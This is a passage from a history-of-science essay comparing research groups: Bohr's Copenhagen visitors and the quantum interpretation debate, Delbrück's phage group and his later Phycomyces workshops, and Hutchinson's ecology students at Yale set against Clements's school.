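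In the summer of 1925, back in Göttingen, Heisenberg did the same to the motion of the electron itself. He gave up the orbit, which nobody had ever observed, and put in its place a table with an entry $X(n,m)$ for each pair of states. To calculate an energy he had to multiply such tables. Since $\nu(n,k) + \nu(k,m) = \nu(n,m)$, the frequencies match only if the rule is

$$(XY)(n,m) = \sum_k X(n,k)\,Y(k,m).$$

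Under this rule, $XY$ and $YX$ are usually different, unlike the products of ordinary numbers, which are the same in either order. Born recognised the rule as matrix multiplication, and he and Jordan developed the idea into a full theory.

Bohr had no part in that last step. On 31 August 1925 Heisenberg wrote to him that, as Kramers had perhaps mentioned, he had "committed" a paper on quantum mechanics. He said he would like to hear Bohr's opinion, but the paper was already due to appear in the journal's next issue.

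Heisenberg's second stay in Copenhagen, in the winter of 1926–27, was less comfortable. By then Schrödinger had produced a rival version of the theory that used waves, and Halvorson (2025), in *Niels Bohr*, says Bohr championed it against Heisenberg's protests. While Bohr was away skiing in Norway, Heisenberg worked out the uncertainty relations, which limit how precisely an electron's position and momentum can both be fixed, and sent them to Pauli in a fourteen-page letter. When Bohr returned, he accepted the relations but strongly objected to Heisenberg's explanation that measuring the position disturbs the momentum. Bohr thought the indeterminacy had a more fundamental source in the concepts that physicists were trying to apply.

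### Master and disciples

Kojevnikov uses histories like this one to challenge the traditional picture of Bohr as a sage who brought out the genius in his pupils. He argues that by the mid-1920s Bohr's own programme was in difficulty, and that the visitors rescued it with skills they had acquired elsewhere. The old theory indeed could not give the spectrum of anything heavier than ionised helium, according to the American Institute of Physics (2025). In 1924 Bohr, Kramers and Slater tried to avoid Einstein's particles of light by giving up the strict conservation of energy in individual atomic events, but an experiment soon refuted their proposal. Halvorson calls this Bohr's last personal attempt to unify the old theory. Afterwards Bohr guided and supervised, while Heisenberg and Schrödinger supplied the new ideas.

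Heisenberg's letters support Kojevnikov's account quite well. Heisenberg arrived with mathematical training from two other centres and a low opinion of Bohr's model, and he finished the decisive paper without asking Bohr. Much of the evidence for the traditional picture comes from participants' recollections decades later. Dahn notes in his Physics Today review that Bohr and Heisenberg both played down their early disagreements after the Second World War.

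Still, the visitors did not work alone. Heisenberg's tables extended his earlier work with Kramers in Copenhagen, which drew on Bohr's correspondence principle, the requirement that quantum theory agree with classical physics when the quantum numbers are large. Slater's case looks more like the old picture, though an unflattering version of it. He arrived with a theory that included particles of light, and Bohr and Kramers persuaded him to drop them. Dahn also stresses how much power senior men like Bohr and Born held over young researchers on temporary funding.

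Schrödinger fits neither account well. When he invented wave mechanics, he was a professor in Zurich in his late thirties, not a postdoctoral visitor.

Kojevnikov's claim that Bohr and his visitors influenced each other is convincing for the physics of 1924–27. He gives less weight to the implication that visitors who brought the missing skills had learned them from Sommerfeld, Born and others, in research schools of the older kind. Bohr's institute worked so well because it could draw fully trained physicists from several rival schools. The same arrangement would have produced much less in a field where nobody else was training beginners.

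### The turn to the nucleus

In the 1930s, Bohr shifted his institute's research from the atom's electrons to its nucleus. Aaserud used the records of the Rockefeller Foundation, which had taken over the IEB's work, to trace the change, and found that funding and refugees had a lot to do with it.

Physicists discovered the neutron and the positron in 1932. Bohr followed the news closely but started no nuclear experiments. He spent his time talking with his young visitors, and had complained the year before that living at the institute drew him into theoretical discussion and away from planning experiments. He was mainly interested in the philosophical side of biology, which also occupied his visitor Max Delbrück, and in extending quantum theory to relativity.

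After the Nazi dismissals of 1933, the Rockefeller Foundation set up an emergency programme for refugees, but only for established scientists. Bohr had first wanted help for young scientists, but he applied for the salaries of two old friends, the experimental physicist James Franck and the chemist George de Hevesy, and the foundation granted both for three years. The three men had not settled what Franck and de Hevesy would work on. Franck started with the fluorescence of green leaves.

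Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had just begun bombarding one element after another with neutrons, a fairly cheap kind of experiment. Two former institute directors would need equipment, assistants and a project anyway, so Bohr steered them towards nuclear research. He also brought in Otto Robert Frisch, a young refugee with experience of nuclear experiments, to help Franck, who had none. By the end of 1934 the Copenhagen group had published one paper, and Franck complained that other people's reports of the same findings kept appearing in *Nature* before he could write his own.

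Bohr's institute needed larger grants to build larger machines, but the Rockefeller Foundation now wanted to fund biology, and its officers had found Bohr's ideas on biology too vague to support. In October 1934 Bohr offered them a definite project, in which a high-voltage machine would make radioactive forms of ordinary elements and Hevesy would trace these through living bodies. Bohr described the high-voltage laboratory to the Carlsberg Foundation as nuclear physics and did not mention that the American money was for biology. Hevesy assured the Americans that the project was in no way an attempt to get equipment for pure physics. The Rockefeller Foundation approved the grant in April 1935, including money for a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles in a spiral. The cyclotron started up in November 1938 and was the first in Europe.

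Hevesy did the biology very well, but his group worked apart from the physicists, who carried on their discussions as before and turned more and more to nuclear problems. In 1936 Bohr proposed that a particle striking a nucleus shares its energy among all the particles inside, forming a "compound nucleus" that only later breaks up. That year, nuclear papers made up most of the institute's output for the first time.

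Aaserud concludes that developments in physics alone cannot explain the change. His case is strong for the timing and for the new experiments, but the theorists would probably have turned to the nucleus anyway, since theoretical physicists elsewhere were doing so. The episode also shows a weakness of the visitor model. People who will leave within a year can bring new ideas, but they can't easily build a laboratory, and starting one took two senior men and a longer grant.

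### Did the network shut out rival interpretations?

Physicists agree on how to calculate with quantum mechanics but not on what it means. In the textbook "Copenhagen interpretation", roughly, a particle has no definite position until someone measures it, and chance is a basic feature of nature. Bohr's own central idea was complementarity. He held that descriptions such as "wave" and "particle" exclude each other, but that a full account needs both.

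In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published an alternative to standard quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions and move deterministically. It gave the same predictions as the standard theory. Most physicists ignored it, and some were hostile. Several historians have blamed this response on the dominance of Bohr's circle in the field.

Beller (1999), in *Quantum Dialogue*, argues that the Copenhagen view was one of several competing approaches and won largely because Bohr and his colleagues were skilled at rhetoric. The philosopher James Cushing had argued in a 1994 book that its victory was a historical accident and that a deterministic theory could have won instead. *Conundrums in Copenhagen*, a review in Times Higher Education (2000), called Beller's analysis bold without endorsing it. Another review, titled *Book review*, complained that she told the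 early history in a way that prepared readers for her conclusions.

Freire's *Science and exile* examines in more detail why physicists neglected Bohm's theory. Some writers blamed politics, because Bohm had refused to answer a congressional committee's questions about his communist links, lost his post at Princeton and moved to Brazil. Freire finds that this mattered less than how physicists thought about questions of interpretation. Bohr's supporters succeeded in presenting the dispute as philosophy, which professional physicists could ignore. Courses and textbooks left out the rival interpretations, and most physicists assumed the founders had settled the matter. *Do we really understand quantum mechanics?* recalls a general feeling that reopening it after Bohr and Einstein was pretentious and perhaps in bad taste. The Nobel laureate Murray Gell-Mann said that Bohr had "brainwashed a whole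 generation of theorists".

Other historians deny that there was a single doctrine to impose. Howard, in *Who Invented the "Copenhagen Interpretation"?*, argues that the unified version was largely Heisenberg's invention in the mid-1950s. Bohr's account of measurement did not involve a sudden collapse of the wave function and gave no special role to the observer's mind. Critics such as Bohm and the philosopher Karl Popper then spread Heisenberg's version because it gave them something to attack. Bolzenetti, in *There is no Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics*, likewise argues that later writers combined competing ideas. Jordan's 1936 textbook is an example of how this could happen. According to *Quantum Mechanics in Context*, it presented quantum theory as a vindication of his own positivism and attached Bohr's principles to it.

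The members of the network disagreed. Born thought it would be silly and arrogant to rule out a return to determinism. Dirac came to think it quite possible that Einstein would turn out to be right. Pauli first dismissed Bohm's theory, later admitted to Bohm that he could find no contradiction in it, and then rejected it on other grounds.

None of this really answers Freire, because people can disagree about what a theory means and still agree that its rivals are not worth working on. The physicist Fritz Bopp came close to saying this at a symposium in Bristol, when he granted that nobody could refute Bohm's theory but added, "we don't believe in it". The evidence on this point favours the critics, since students had few chances to learn about an alternative and a young physicist who pursued one was taking a risk.

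It is much less clear that Bohr's network caused this. Einstein and Schrödinger, the most famous opponents of the Copenhagen view, didn't like Bohm's theory either, and Einstein called it "too cheap". Bohm was also able to publish his papers in the leading American journal. He and his collaborators had no new results, which is usually enough for physicists to lose interest. Freire cites a count of 43 quantum mechanics textbooks from 1928 to 1937 in which 40 dealt with the uncertainty principle and only 8 with complementarity, so Bohr was not indoctrinating a generation through textbooks. Most students seem to have learned to calculate and heard little about interpretation of any kind.

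Halvorson suggests that one reason is that Bohr passed on his philosophy mainly in person, to people who had been in Copenhagen or knew someone who had. His writings were difficult and postwar physics teaching had little room for them, so his ideas reached later physicists in simplified form or not at all. The visitors carried away the mathematics of quantum mechanics far more successfully than Bohr's reasons for thinking its meaning was settled.

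Physicists may have lost something by not pursuing the question. Bohm's theory inspired the Irish physicist John Bell, who proved in the 1960s that no theory in which influences stay local can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Bell's theorem made part of the old argument testable by experiment, and from about 1970 the foundations of quantum mechanics became an active field of research.

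## The phage group and the start of molecular biology

In 1932 Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had worked in Copenhagen, heard Bohr give a lecture called "Light and Life". Bohr suggested that biologists might meet a paradox like the one behind his idea of complementarity in physics. Delbrück took up biology to look for it. He never found it, but the people he gathered founded a branch of molecular biology, which explains living things by the structure and behaviour of their large molecules.

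The phage group studied bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. One phage enters a bacterium, and about half an hour later the cell bursts and releases some 200 more. Delbrück hoped to learn from studying something so simple how living matter copies itself, and so what a gene is. His case is especially useful because he later tried to build a second field, on a light-sensitive fungus, in the same place and by much the same means.

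### From physics to phage

In *How It Was*, an oral history, Delbrück called his first work in biology "black market research". His paid job in Berlin, from 1932, was to advise the physicist Lise Meitner on theory. He also ran a private seminar, mostly at his mother's house, for a few physicists whom the Nazis had pushed out of academic life, and he invited biologists too. One result was a 1935 paper with the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and K. G. Zimmer, who measured the radiation doses. They argued that genes are fairly stable large molecules, based on the way radiation causes mutations in flies. The paper appeared in a Göttingen journal that, Delbrück said, nobody read unless someone sent them a copy.

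Delbrück had to attend a political training camp before he could lecture at a German university. He went to two and failed to satisfy the authorities at either. Then a Rockefeller Foundation officer who was checking on its former fellows offered to send him to London. Delbrück asked to go to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) instead, where Thomas Hunt Morgan's group studied heredity in fruit flies, and he arrived in 1937.

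Delbrück tried to read the fly geneticists' papers but gave up because their notation was so dense. Another Caltech researcher, Emory Ellis, had begun to study phage, starting with no knowledge of microbiology. He had some dishes and pipettes, a strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and a litre of Los Angeles sewage from which he had isolated a phage. Ellis spread bacteria over a dish with a diluted sample of phage and left it overnight. The bacteria grew into a cloudy film, in which each phage made a clear hole, called a plaque, about a millimetre wide. Ellis could then count the phages by counting the holes. Delbrück had not dreamed that such simple experiments could be done on something like the atoms of biology, and he asked to join Ellis.

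Like Liebig's potash bulbs, the plaque count was cheap and quick for beginners to learn, and it opened up many questions. Credit for it belongs first to Ellis, and then to Delbrück. After a year Ellis went back to cancer research, apparently because his fellowship required it, and Delbrück carried on without him. The war then kept Delbrück in the United States. From 1940 he taught physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, where the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his $2,500 salary so that he could spend half his time on research.

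### Luria, Hershey and the fluctuation test

At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee trained in medicine. Luria later said they were probably the only two people who saw phage as a problem in molecular biology, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), another part of its memoir of Delbrück. Early in 1943 Delbrück invited Alfred Hershey, a St Louis microbiologist whose papers he and Luria had noticed. He joked that the group now consisted of two enemy aliens and another misfit.

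That year Luria and Delbrück published the result that did most to establish their approach. When phage attacks a bacterial culture, nearly all the bacteria die, but a few survive and pass on their resistance. Either contact with the phage made those few resistant, or they had mutated before it arrived. Nobody could observe directly which was true, because the only way to detect a resistant bacterium was to expose it to phage.

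Luria's idea was to grow many separate cultures, each from a few cells, and count the survivors in each. If contact causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving, and the counts should differ only by luck:

$$\text{variance} \approx \text{mean}.$$

If mutations happen during growth, a mutant that arises five generations before the end leaves $2^5 = 32$ resistant descendants, while one that arises at the end leaves only itself. A few cultures should then contain far more survivors than the rest, and the variance in the counts should be much larger than the mean. Luria wrote to Delbrück about the idea, and two weeks later Delbrück sent back a worked-out mathematical theory. The measured variance was much larger than the mean, so the bacteria had mutated before they were exposed to the phage.

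This was the first real evidence that bacteria inherit through genes, as higher organisms do. It also showed biologists how much a physicist's training could add to an experiment that needed little more than dishes and bacteria.

### An agreement, a course and a meeting

Three researchers were too few to make a field, and Luria in particular thought phage would become important only if more people worked on it. The group grew through the phage treaty, the summer course and regular meetings.

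The seven phages of the 1944 treaty were T1 to T7, and their host was *E. coli* strain B. The treaty was already proving useful the next summer. Milislav Demerec, the geneticist who directed the laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor, and his colleague Ugo Fano had catalogued how strain B mutates to resist the seven phages. They concluded that many of these mutations occur independently. Joseph Reynolds, from Delbrück's university, tested this by exposing the bacteria to one phage after another and keeping the survivors, until he had a strain that resisted all seven. The mutations combined much as Demerec and Fano had found. One of his intermediate strains resisted every phage except T6, so it could be used as a quick test for T6. Reynolds could check their conclusion and produce a tool for others to use only because everyone was working with the same organisms.

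The first course ran from 23 July to 11 August 1945. The Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945) reprints the outline sent to prospective students. Students were to spend nine half-days in the laboratory and nine more working through their results. The admission test covered arithmetic, exponential functions and calculus.

The test makes sense once one sees what students had to calculate. To find how many phages a stock contains, one dilutes it and counts plaques. If a tenth of a millilitre of a million-fold dilution produces 150 plaques, the stock holds

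$$\frac{150}{0.1 \times 10^{-6}} = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

phages per millilitre. Exponentials come in when phages meet bacteria. If there are $m$ phages for every bacterium and they attach at random, the share of bacteria that receive exactly $k$ of them is

$$P(k) = \frac{m^k e^{-m}}{k!}.$$

With one phage to ten bacteria ($m = 0.1$), about 95 percent of the infected cells receive only one phage. With five phages to each bacterium, fewer than 1 percent of the cells escape infection. A student who could do this calculation could choose between single and multiple infection by adjusting the ratio of phages to bacteria.

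The course used both kinds in its central experiment, one-step growth, which students repeated three times. They mixed phages with bacteria, waited for the phages to attach, and diluted the mixture so heavily that newly released phages would not find another host. They then took samples every few minutes and counted plaques. The count stays level at first, because an unburst cell makes a single plaque however many phages are growing inside it. When the cells burst, the count jumps and then levels off again. The time before the jump shows how long a phage takes to multiply, and the height of the jump shows the average yield per cell.

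In the ninth and last session, students infected bacteria with two kinds of phage at once and found that only one kind grew. Delbrück was working on exceptions to this rule that summer. In three weeks he took beginners from preparing a stock of phage to experiments close to his own research, and several of them stayed on to do small projects.

Only six people enrolled in the first course, including a professor of bacteriology, Stuart Mudd, and three researchers with doctorates. The course then ran every year for 26 years and taught well over 400 people. The first ten courses averaged 13 students. Delbrück was the principal instructor for only the first three. Maloy credits successor courses and published laboratory manuals with spreading the methods further.

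Delbrück remembered that only a few students became phage workers, but many more learned to read the phage literature with understanding. His recollection fits the count of at least 30 out of 130 students (23 percent) for the first ten courses. It also suggests that this count leaves out part of the courses' effect. Rollin Hotchkiss, one of the original six, did his best-known work on other bacteria, helping to prove that genes consist of DNA.

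All three founders were among the eight people at the first phage meeting, in Nashville. From 1950 the meetings took place every year at Cold Spring Harbor. By then the course had also become an informal requirement for entering the field. *Delbruck*, a profile that Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science* published when the three founders won the Nobel Prize in 1969, calls the course indispensable for anyone who wanted to count as a phage biologist.

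### Caltech and the recruits

At Vanderbilt, Delbrück had no biology students and only one recruit, A. H. Doermann. That changed when he returned to Caltech as a professor in 1947. Unlike Bohr, who had endlessly rewritten his own papers with a helper, Delbrück made other people finish theirs. He took colleagues to Caltech's marine laboratory, locked them up with paper and pencils, and ordered them to write. They criticised one another's drafts, his wife Manny typed, and after three days everyone had a paper. Thomas Anderson, who took some of the first electron microscope pictures of phage, remembered him less as a guide than as a critic and a sometimes merciless logician.

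Up to 1953, about as many of the phage group's recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Return to Caltech* (1993). Many of them already had posts elsewhere or were someone else's students. James Watson, a biologist, was Luria's doctoral student and met the wider group at Cold Spring Harbor in the summer of 1948. Elie Wollman came to Caltech from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, Ole Maaløe from Copenhagen, and Jean Weigle from Geneva, where he headed the physics institute. The group was an invisible college with a research school at Caltech, and its members could take the methods home to their own laboratories. In *The development of a scientific specialty*, Mullins (1972) used the group as his case study of how such a network becomes a specialty.

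Delbrück also brought the approach to Germany himself. He taught a phage course in Cologne in 1956 and later spent two years there setting up molecular genetics. He also advised the new University of Constance on its natural sciences faculty. He recalled that the faculty ended up consisting almost entirely of molecular biology, including the chemistry.

Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* (1944), which made Delbrück's 1935 theory of the gene famous, probably brought in some of the physicists, though how many is uncertain. In *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, Olby (1990) reports the historian Edward Yoxen's argument that people at the time thought the book was mainly about whether life obeys the second law of thermodynamics, and that it became famous as a work on genes only later. Watson, however, said that Schrödinger's portrait of Delbrück drew him in.

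As in Copenhagen, the founder's methods spread much more widely than his philosophy. As far as Olby can tell, Bohr's paradox motivated only two molecular biologists, Delbrück and his Caltech colleague Gunther Stent. The rest correctly expected ordinary physics and chemistry to explain the gene.

### What the agreement left out

The treaty made results comparable by restricting work to seven phages, but the restriction also made some results hard to get. All seven phages kill the cells they infect. Other phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium, which copies them along with its own genes for many generations until one of them becomes active and bursts the cell. Someone who worked only with T1 to T7 would never see this behavior, called lysogeny.

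Arun (2024), reviewing William C. Summers's recent history *The American Phage Group*, reports Summers's finding that the group excluded lysogeny simply because it interfered with their agenda. Phyllis Margaretten, a graduate student on the first phage course at Cold Spring Harbor, spent part of the summer of 1945 on a newly isolated phage that needed extra broth and salt and would not clear a liquid culture. According to the report on her project, researchers also tended to discard such "difficult" viruses early because they grew badly under standard conditions. So at least one person there had noticed that the group's methods affected which phages it studied.

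André Lwoff took up lysogeny at the Pasteur Institute in about 1949. He had met the phage group at a Cold Spring Harbor symposium three years earlier and liked the atmosphere, but he had never taken the course. He showed that each lysogenic bacterium has the ability to produce phage, and that this ability does not come from a contaminated culture. His colleagues François Jacob and Jacques Monod later explained how a cell switches genes on and off. Jacob had worked on lysogeny, and a dormant phage is a good example of genes that a cell keeps switched off.

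The Americans' omission of lysogeny therefore did limited damage, because a strong institute in Paris with its own interests was working on it, and people moved freely between the two groups. Many members of the phage group later spent time in Paris. If Cold Spring Harbor had been the only place to learn about phage, researchers might have taken up lysogeny much later.

Biochemists had their own theory of phage, and Delbrück set out to defeat it. John Northrop of the Rockefeller Institute, an authority on enzymes, thought that bacteria might make phage from a precursor, as the body makes some digestive enzymes. Albert Krueger published experiments supporting this idea. Delbrück thought the experiments were bad, and he told his biographers that for several years his papers were largely aimed at destroying the two men's case. He was right that there was no such precursor, but Northrop's view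 of phage as something the bacterium produces fits lysogeny better than the view of phage as an invader.

The group was also slow to follow up the most important chemical result of the time. In 1943 Oswald Avery found that DNA could transfer a heritable trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Delbrück learned of this almost at once, because Avery described it in a letter to his brother at Vanderbilt, who showed Delbrück the letter. Over the next few years, most of the evidence that made DNA credible as the hereditary material came from biochemists and cell chemists. Erwin Chargaff showed in 1949 that DNA does not just repeat the same four units monotonously. The belief that it did had been the main reason for thinking DNA too simple to carry heredity. Others found that cells with two sets of chromosomes contain twice as much DNA as cells with one.

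Phage researchers also used chemical methods. Creager's *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group* describes how they labelled phages with radioactive phosphorus to trace genetic material from parent to offspring, though this did not at first settle how the material was passed on. In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase used the phage T2 to show that a phage's DNA enters the bacterium while most of its protein stays outside. Their result convinced many people who had not been persuaded by earlier work that DNA is the genetic material.

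The phage group does not deserve all the blame for the nine years between Avery's letter and Hershey's experiment. Nearly everyone believed that genes were made of protein, and critics suspected that traces of protein had contaminated Avery's DNA. But the group's agenda does seem to have slowed it somewhat. Its members knew a lot about how phages are inherited but had little interest in what they are made of.

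### Other founders, and the Rockefeller Foundation

The term "molecular biology" came from outside the phage group. Warren Weaver, who directed natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, introduced it in 1938 for a broad programme of using new physical instruments to study the cell. In Olby's view, William Astbury at Leeds carried out that programme most explicitly. Astbury used X-rays to work out the structure of keratin, the protein in wool and horn, and his laboratory took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes DNA.

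In the 1960s, Stent claimed that molecular biology had grown chiefly out of the phage group. John Kendrew, who had worked on the structure of proteins in Cambridge, replied that it had two roots, an American school that asked how living things pass on information and a British school that asked what shape their molecules have. The double helix of 1953 supports Kendrew's view well, because it was the work of Watson, from the phage group, and Francis Crick, from the British school. Olby also includes the biochemists, one of whom called molecular biologists "biochemists practising without a licence", and the people who studied plant viruses.

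The Rockefeller Foundation supported several of these lines of work, so it is hard to separate Delbrück's influence on his group from the foundation's. The foundation brought him to Caltech, renewed his fellowship, alerted him to the post at Vanderbilt and paid half his salary there. It also gave money to the association that ran the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory, and one of the six students on the first course held a Rockefeller fellowship. The foundation's officers had found Bohr's ideas about biology too vague to fund, yet they supported Delbrück for years while he pursued them.

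Phage research was cheap, and the half of Delbrück's salary that the foundation paid came to only $1,250 a year. Without that money, he would have been teaching physics full time when he and Luria did their most important work. But the foundation also backed many people in the 1930s who did not start new fields, so its money cannot be the whole explanation.

The historian Pnina Abir-Am was more critical of the foundation's policy. She argued that physicists, whose science had high status, set out to conquer biology, which had low status, and that their expensive instruments gave them the power to do so. In her view, molecular biology's successes came from biological thinking. Olby accepts that status mattered but is not convinced that the newcomers lacked biological ideas. He also points out that most of the field's founders did not train as physicists. Delbrück and Crick did, but Luria trained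 in medicine, Max Perutz in chemistry, and Watson, Jacob and Monod in biology. The idea of conquest by instruments doesn't fit the phage group, which worked mainly with dishes of bacteria and took its key methods from genetics and virology.

### A history written by participants

Much of what people know about the phage group comes from its members. *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology* (Cairns, Stent and Watson, 1966), the best-known source, is a collection of stories for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday. Nearly all the contributors were biologists whose careers he had strongly influenced, so the book would make him look very important whatever his influence on the field as a whole.

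In the 1980s, Abir-Am argued that scientists' tributes to their heroes, including a memorial volume for Monod, had built a founding myth for molecular biology that helped the new discipline look legitimate. Arun likewise finds that several of the earlier popular accounts read as tributes to individuals rather than as histories. Summers tried to correct this by writing about lesser-known members of the group and about phage research in other countries, but Arun notes that Summers's subtitle still presents the American group as "the founders of molecular biology".

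The charge is fair about emphasis, but it doesn't show that the participants got their facts wrong. The Long Island Biological Association's report on the course, which appeared before there was any legend to protect, confirms their account of the dates, the experiments and the admission test. The association was looking for donors, so it had reasons to sound pleased, yet it listed the six students by name and described the number of active phage researchers as "exceedingly limited". Delbrück's own recollections also contradict parts of the myth, since he credited Ellis with the method and Luria with promoting the course.

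The claim about effects is the weak point because the figure of at least 30 recognised researchers comes from a memoir that was written to honour Delbrück and includes no criteria for who counted as recognised.

### The same leader and a fungus

The memoir of Delbrück quotes a judgement that the excitement of a growing research cluster probably has to come from someone with his "charismatic force of personality". Delbrück's second field is a rough test of that idea. In the early 1950s he decided that phage research was in good hands and turned to how organisms sense their surroundings. He again looked for the simplest suitable organism and chose *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose tall spore-bearing stalks grow towards light.

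In 1965 he began a series of workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor. The table compares them with the phage courses, using numbers from the National Academy of Sciences memoir.

| | Phage | *Phycomyces* |
|---|---|---|
| Delbrück's age at the start | 38 | 58 |
| Events | 26 annual courses; the first lasted three weeks | 8 workshops over twelve years, about two months each |
| Total attendance | Well over 400 | More than 100 |
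| Average per event | About 16 (13 in the first ten years) | About 13 |
| Delbrück's part | Principal instructor of the first three | Led or took part in all eight |

Each *Phycomyces* workshop drew about as many people as the early phage courses, and participants stayed much longer. But attendance figures don't show how many people went on working with the fungus. In 1969 *Engineering and Science* described the *Phycomyces* group as small, though that was only four years after the first workshop. *Phycomyces* never became as important to the study of the senses as phage had been to genetics.

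Delbrück had picked a subject of wide interest, since by 1969 the nervous system was one of the most active areas of biology. According to Robinson in *Delbrück, Max*, the problem was his choice of organism, because a fungus has too little in common with animals to reveal much about how they perceive. Phage had been a good substitute for higher organisms because both turned out to use the same kind of genetic material, but a fungus can respond to light without nerves. Two other phage researchers who moved into behaviour, Seymour Benzer and Sydney Brenner, chose flies and nematode worms, which do have nervous systems, and much larger fields grew up around both.

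One pair of cases can't isolate the cause. Delbrück was twenty years older the second time, had no partners to match Luria and Hershey, and faced many more competitors than he had during the war. Still, charisma and a good summer course were evidently not enough. The choice of organism most likely explains the difference, since it determined whether anyone outside the group had a use for the results. His personal involvement doesn't explain it, because other people ran most of the phage courses, while he attended every *Phycomyces* workshop.

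## Hutchinson's students at Yale and theoretical ecology

While Delbrück was getting phage researchers to agree to work on the same seven viruses and one bacterium, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson was training students at Yale University who studied mostly different organisms from one another. Ecology is the study of how living things interact with one another and with their surroundings, and in the 1940s it had little prestige. The editor of the journal *Ecology* complained in 1948 that people constantly questioned its right to be considered a science. Over the next twenty years, Hutchinson and his students made parts of ecology mathematical. Some of their successors then relied so heavily on competition between species as an explanation that critics accused them of finding it in patterns that chance could have produced.

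### A different animal for each student

Hutchinson came to Yale in 1928, aged 25, after a university in Johannesburg dismissed him from teaching. He never earned a doctorate, and the Ecological Society of America joked in *G. Evelyn Hutchinson* that "genealogy isn't everything". In his first five years at Yale he published on water bugs, an octopus gland, South African lakes and the past climate of Tibet. Young American professors usually made their names in one subject, and some of his colleagues were unimpressed by his range. But the head of his department, the embryologist Ross Harrison, encouraged him and supported him for tenure.

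His biographer Nancy Slack writes in *Hutchinson, G. Evelyn* that he gave his own students the same freedom. In the 1950s, Willard Hartman wrote his dissertation on sponges, Lawrence Slobodkin on the water flea *Daphnia*, Thomas Goreau on corals, Peter Klopfer on ducks and geese, Alan Kohn on Hawaiian cone shells, and Robert MacArthur on the warblers of Maine. Other students worked on the chemistry of lakes and soils or on pure theory. They used many techniques, including some they had invented.

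Hutchinson's students shared a set of questions and a taste for theory. Gordon Riley, who in 1937 became the first to earn a doctorate under Hutchinson, remembered him insisting that ecologists should study populations as processes, by measuring rates of production and consumption and finding out what changes them. Hutchinson also wanted to know how so many similar species can live in the same place. He thought ecology needed mathematics, and in 1940 he criticised a textbook by Frederic Clements and Victor Shelford, two leaders of the older American ecology, for leaving it out.

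In the early years, Hutchinson taught by working beside his students. As soon as the ice had melted, he and Riley went out on Linsley Pond, near the Yale campus, in a leaky rubber boat that Hutchinson had used in the Himalayas. Riley thought the best part was the conversation. Ivry (2011), in *G. Evelyn Hutchinson and the Invention of Modern Ecology*, mentions a sign on Hutchinson's office door that advised teachers not to try to discourage students, because the attempt would almost certainly succeed.

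Slack calls Hutchinson's students a research group rather than a research school. They shared a philosophy of research but not a research programme, so they fit Geison's definition no better than Bohr's visitors do.

### Two tighter schools

Harrison ran a classic research school at Yale, where he held a chair from 1907 until he became emeritus in 1938. His students concentrated on how salamanders develop, and Slack credits them with definitive work. But when Riley came to Yale in 1935 to join Harrison, he found too many students and too few new problems. Then he heard Hutchinson lecture on lakes. "Unsolved problems stuck out all over the place," he wrote, and within a week he knew where he wanted to be. This is only one student's recollection, but it suggests that a large group with a narrow programme can run short of good problems. Harrison doesn't seem to have wanted everyone to work as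 he did, since he protected Hutchinson.

Clements's school was even more close-knit. He thought a plant community develops through predictable stages towards a final state set by the climate, much as an organism matures. He trained devoted students at the universities of Nebraska and Minnesota. From 1917 the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research body, supported his laboratory near Pikes Peak in Colorado.

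In a 1993 essay, the historian Joel Hagen examined why this school did not outlast its founder, and he summarises his findings in *Clements, Frederic Edward*. The group was productive, but its members always worked on projects Clements had designed. Hagen calls him a benevolent dictator, "but he was a dictator nonetheless". Clements's most successful student, John Weaver, turned down a full-time job at the laboratory and kept his post at Nebraska, but continued to publish with Clements.

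Harvey Hall, a plant taxonomist from Berkeley, also kept his distance from Clements. The two began a joint programme to study plant species by experiment in 1918, and Hagen reports in *Experimentalists and Naturalists* that Hall had complete control of it by 1926. Clements believed he could turn one species into another by transplanting it to a different altitude. Hall never accepted this, and his group eventually refuted it. Clements's idea of studying species by experiment did succeed, but mostly through the work of people who had broken with him.

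Another historian, Ronald Tobey, attributes the decline to the Dust Bowl (the drought and soil erosion of the 1930s), which Clements's theory could not easily explain, as well as to rival approaches and to Clements's retirement and death. His account is compatible with Hagen's, because Tobey studied a wide network of grassland ecologists and Hagen the small group around Clements. Hagen better explains why nobody took over the laboratory's programme, since people who have never chosen their own research problem are badly prepared to lead a school.

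### New branches of ecology

Hutchinson's students were used to choosing research problems, and many of them started new lines of research. The table lists some of the main ones, with dates mostly from Academic Tree's *George Evelyn Hutchinson*, an online list of his trainees.

| Student or postdoctoral researcher | Yale doctorate or stay | Line of research |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Riley | 1937 | Plankton and the productivity of the sea |
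| Edward Deevey | 1938 | History of lakes, from pollen and other remains in their mud |
| Raymond Lindeman | 1941–42 | Flow of energy through an ecosystem |
| W. T. Edmondson | 1942 | Lake biology, later used to reverse pollution in Seattle's Lake Washington |
| Vaughan Bowen | 1948 | Radioactive tracers in nature |
| Frederick Smith, Lawrence Slobodkin | 1950, 1951 | Experiments on population growth |
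| Howard T. Odum | 1951 | Chemical cycles and whole ecosystems |
| Robert MacArthur | 1958 | Mathematical theory of competition and species numbers |

Lindeman's result is the easiest to state. He sorted the living things in a lake into feeding levels: plants, the animals that eat plants, the animals that eat those, and so on. If $\lambda_n$ is the energy that level $n$ takes in each year, the efficiency of each step is

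$$e_n = \frac{\lambda_n}{\lambda_{n-1}}.$$

Living things use most of their energy to stay alive, so $e_n$ is much less than 1. With an efficiency of a tenth, 10,000 units of energy captured by plants leave 1,000 for the plant-eaters, 100 for their predators and only 10 for the next level. Food chains are therefore short. Conniff, in *The founder of modern ecology*, uses the popular name "ten percent law", though the real share varies a good deal.

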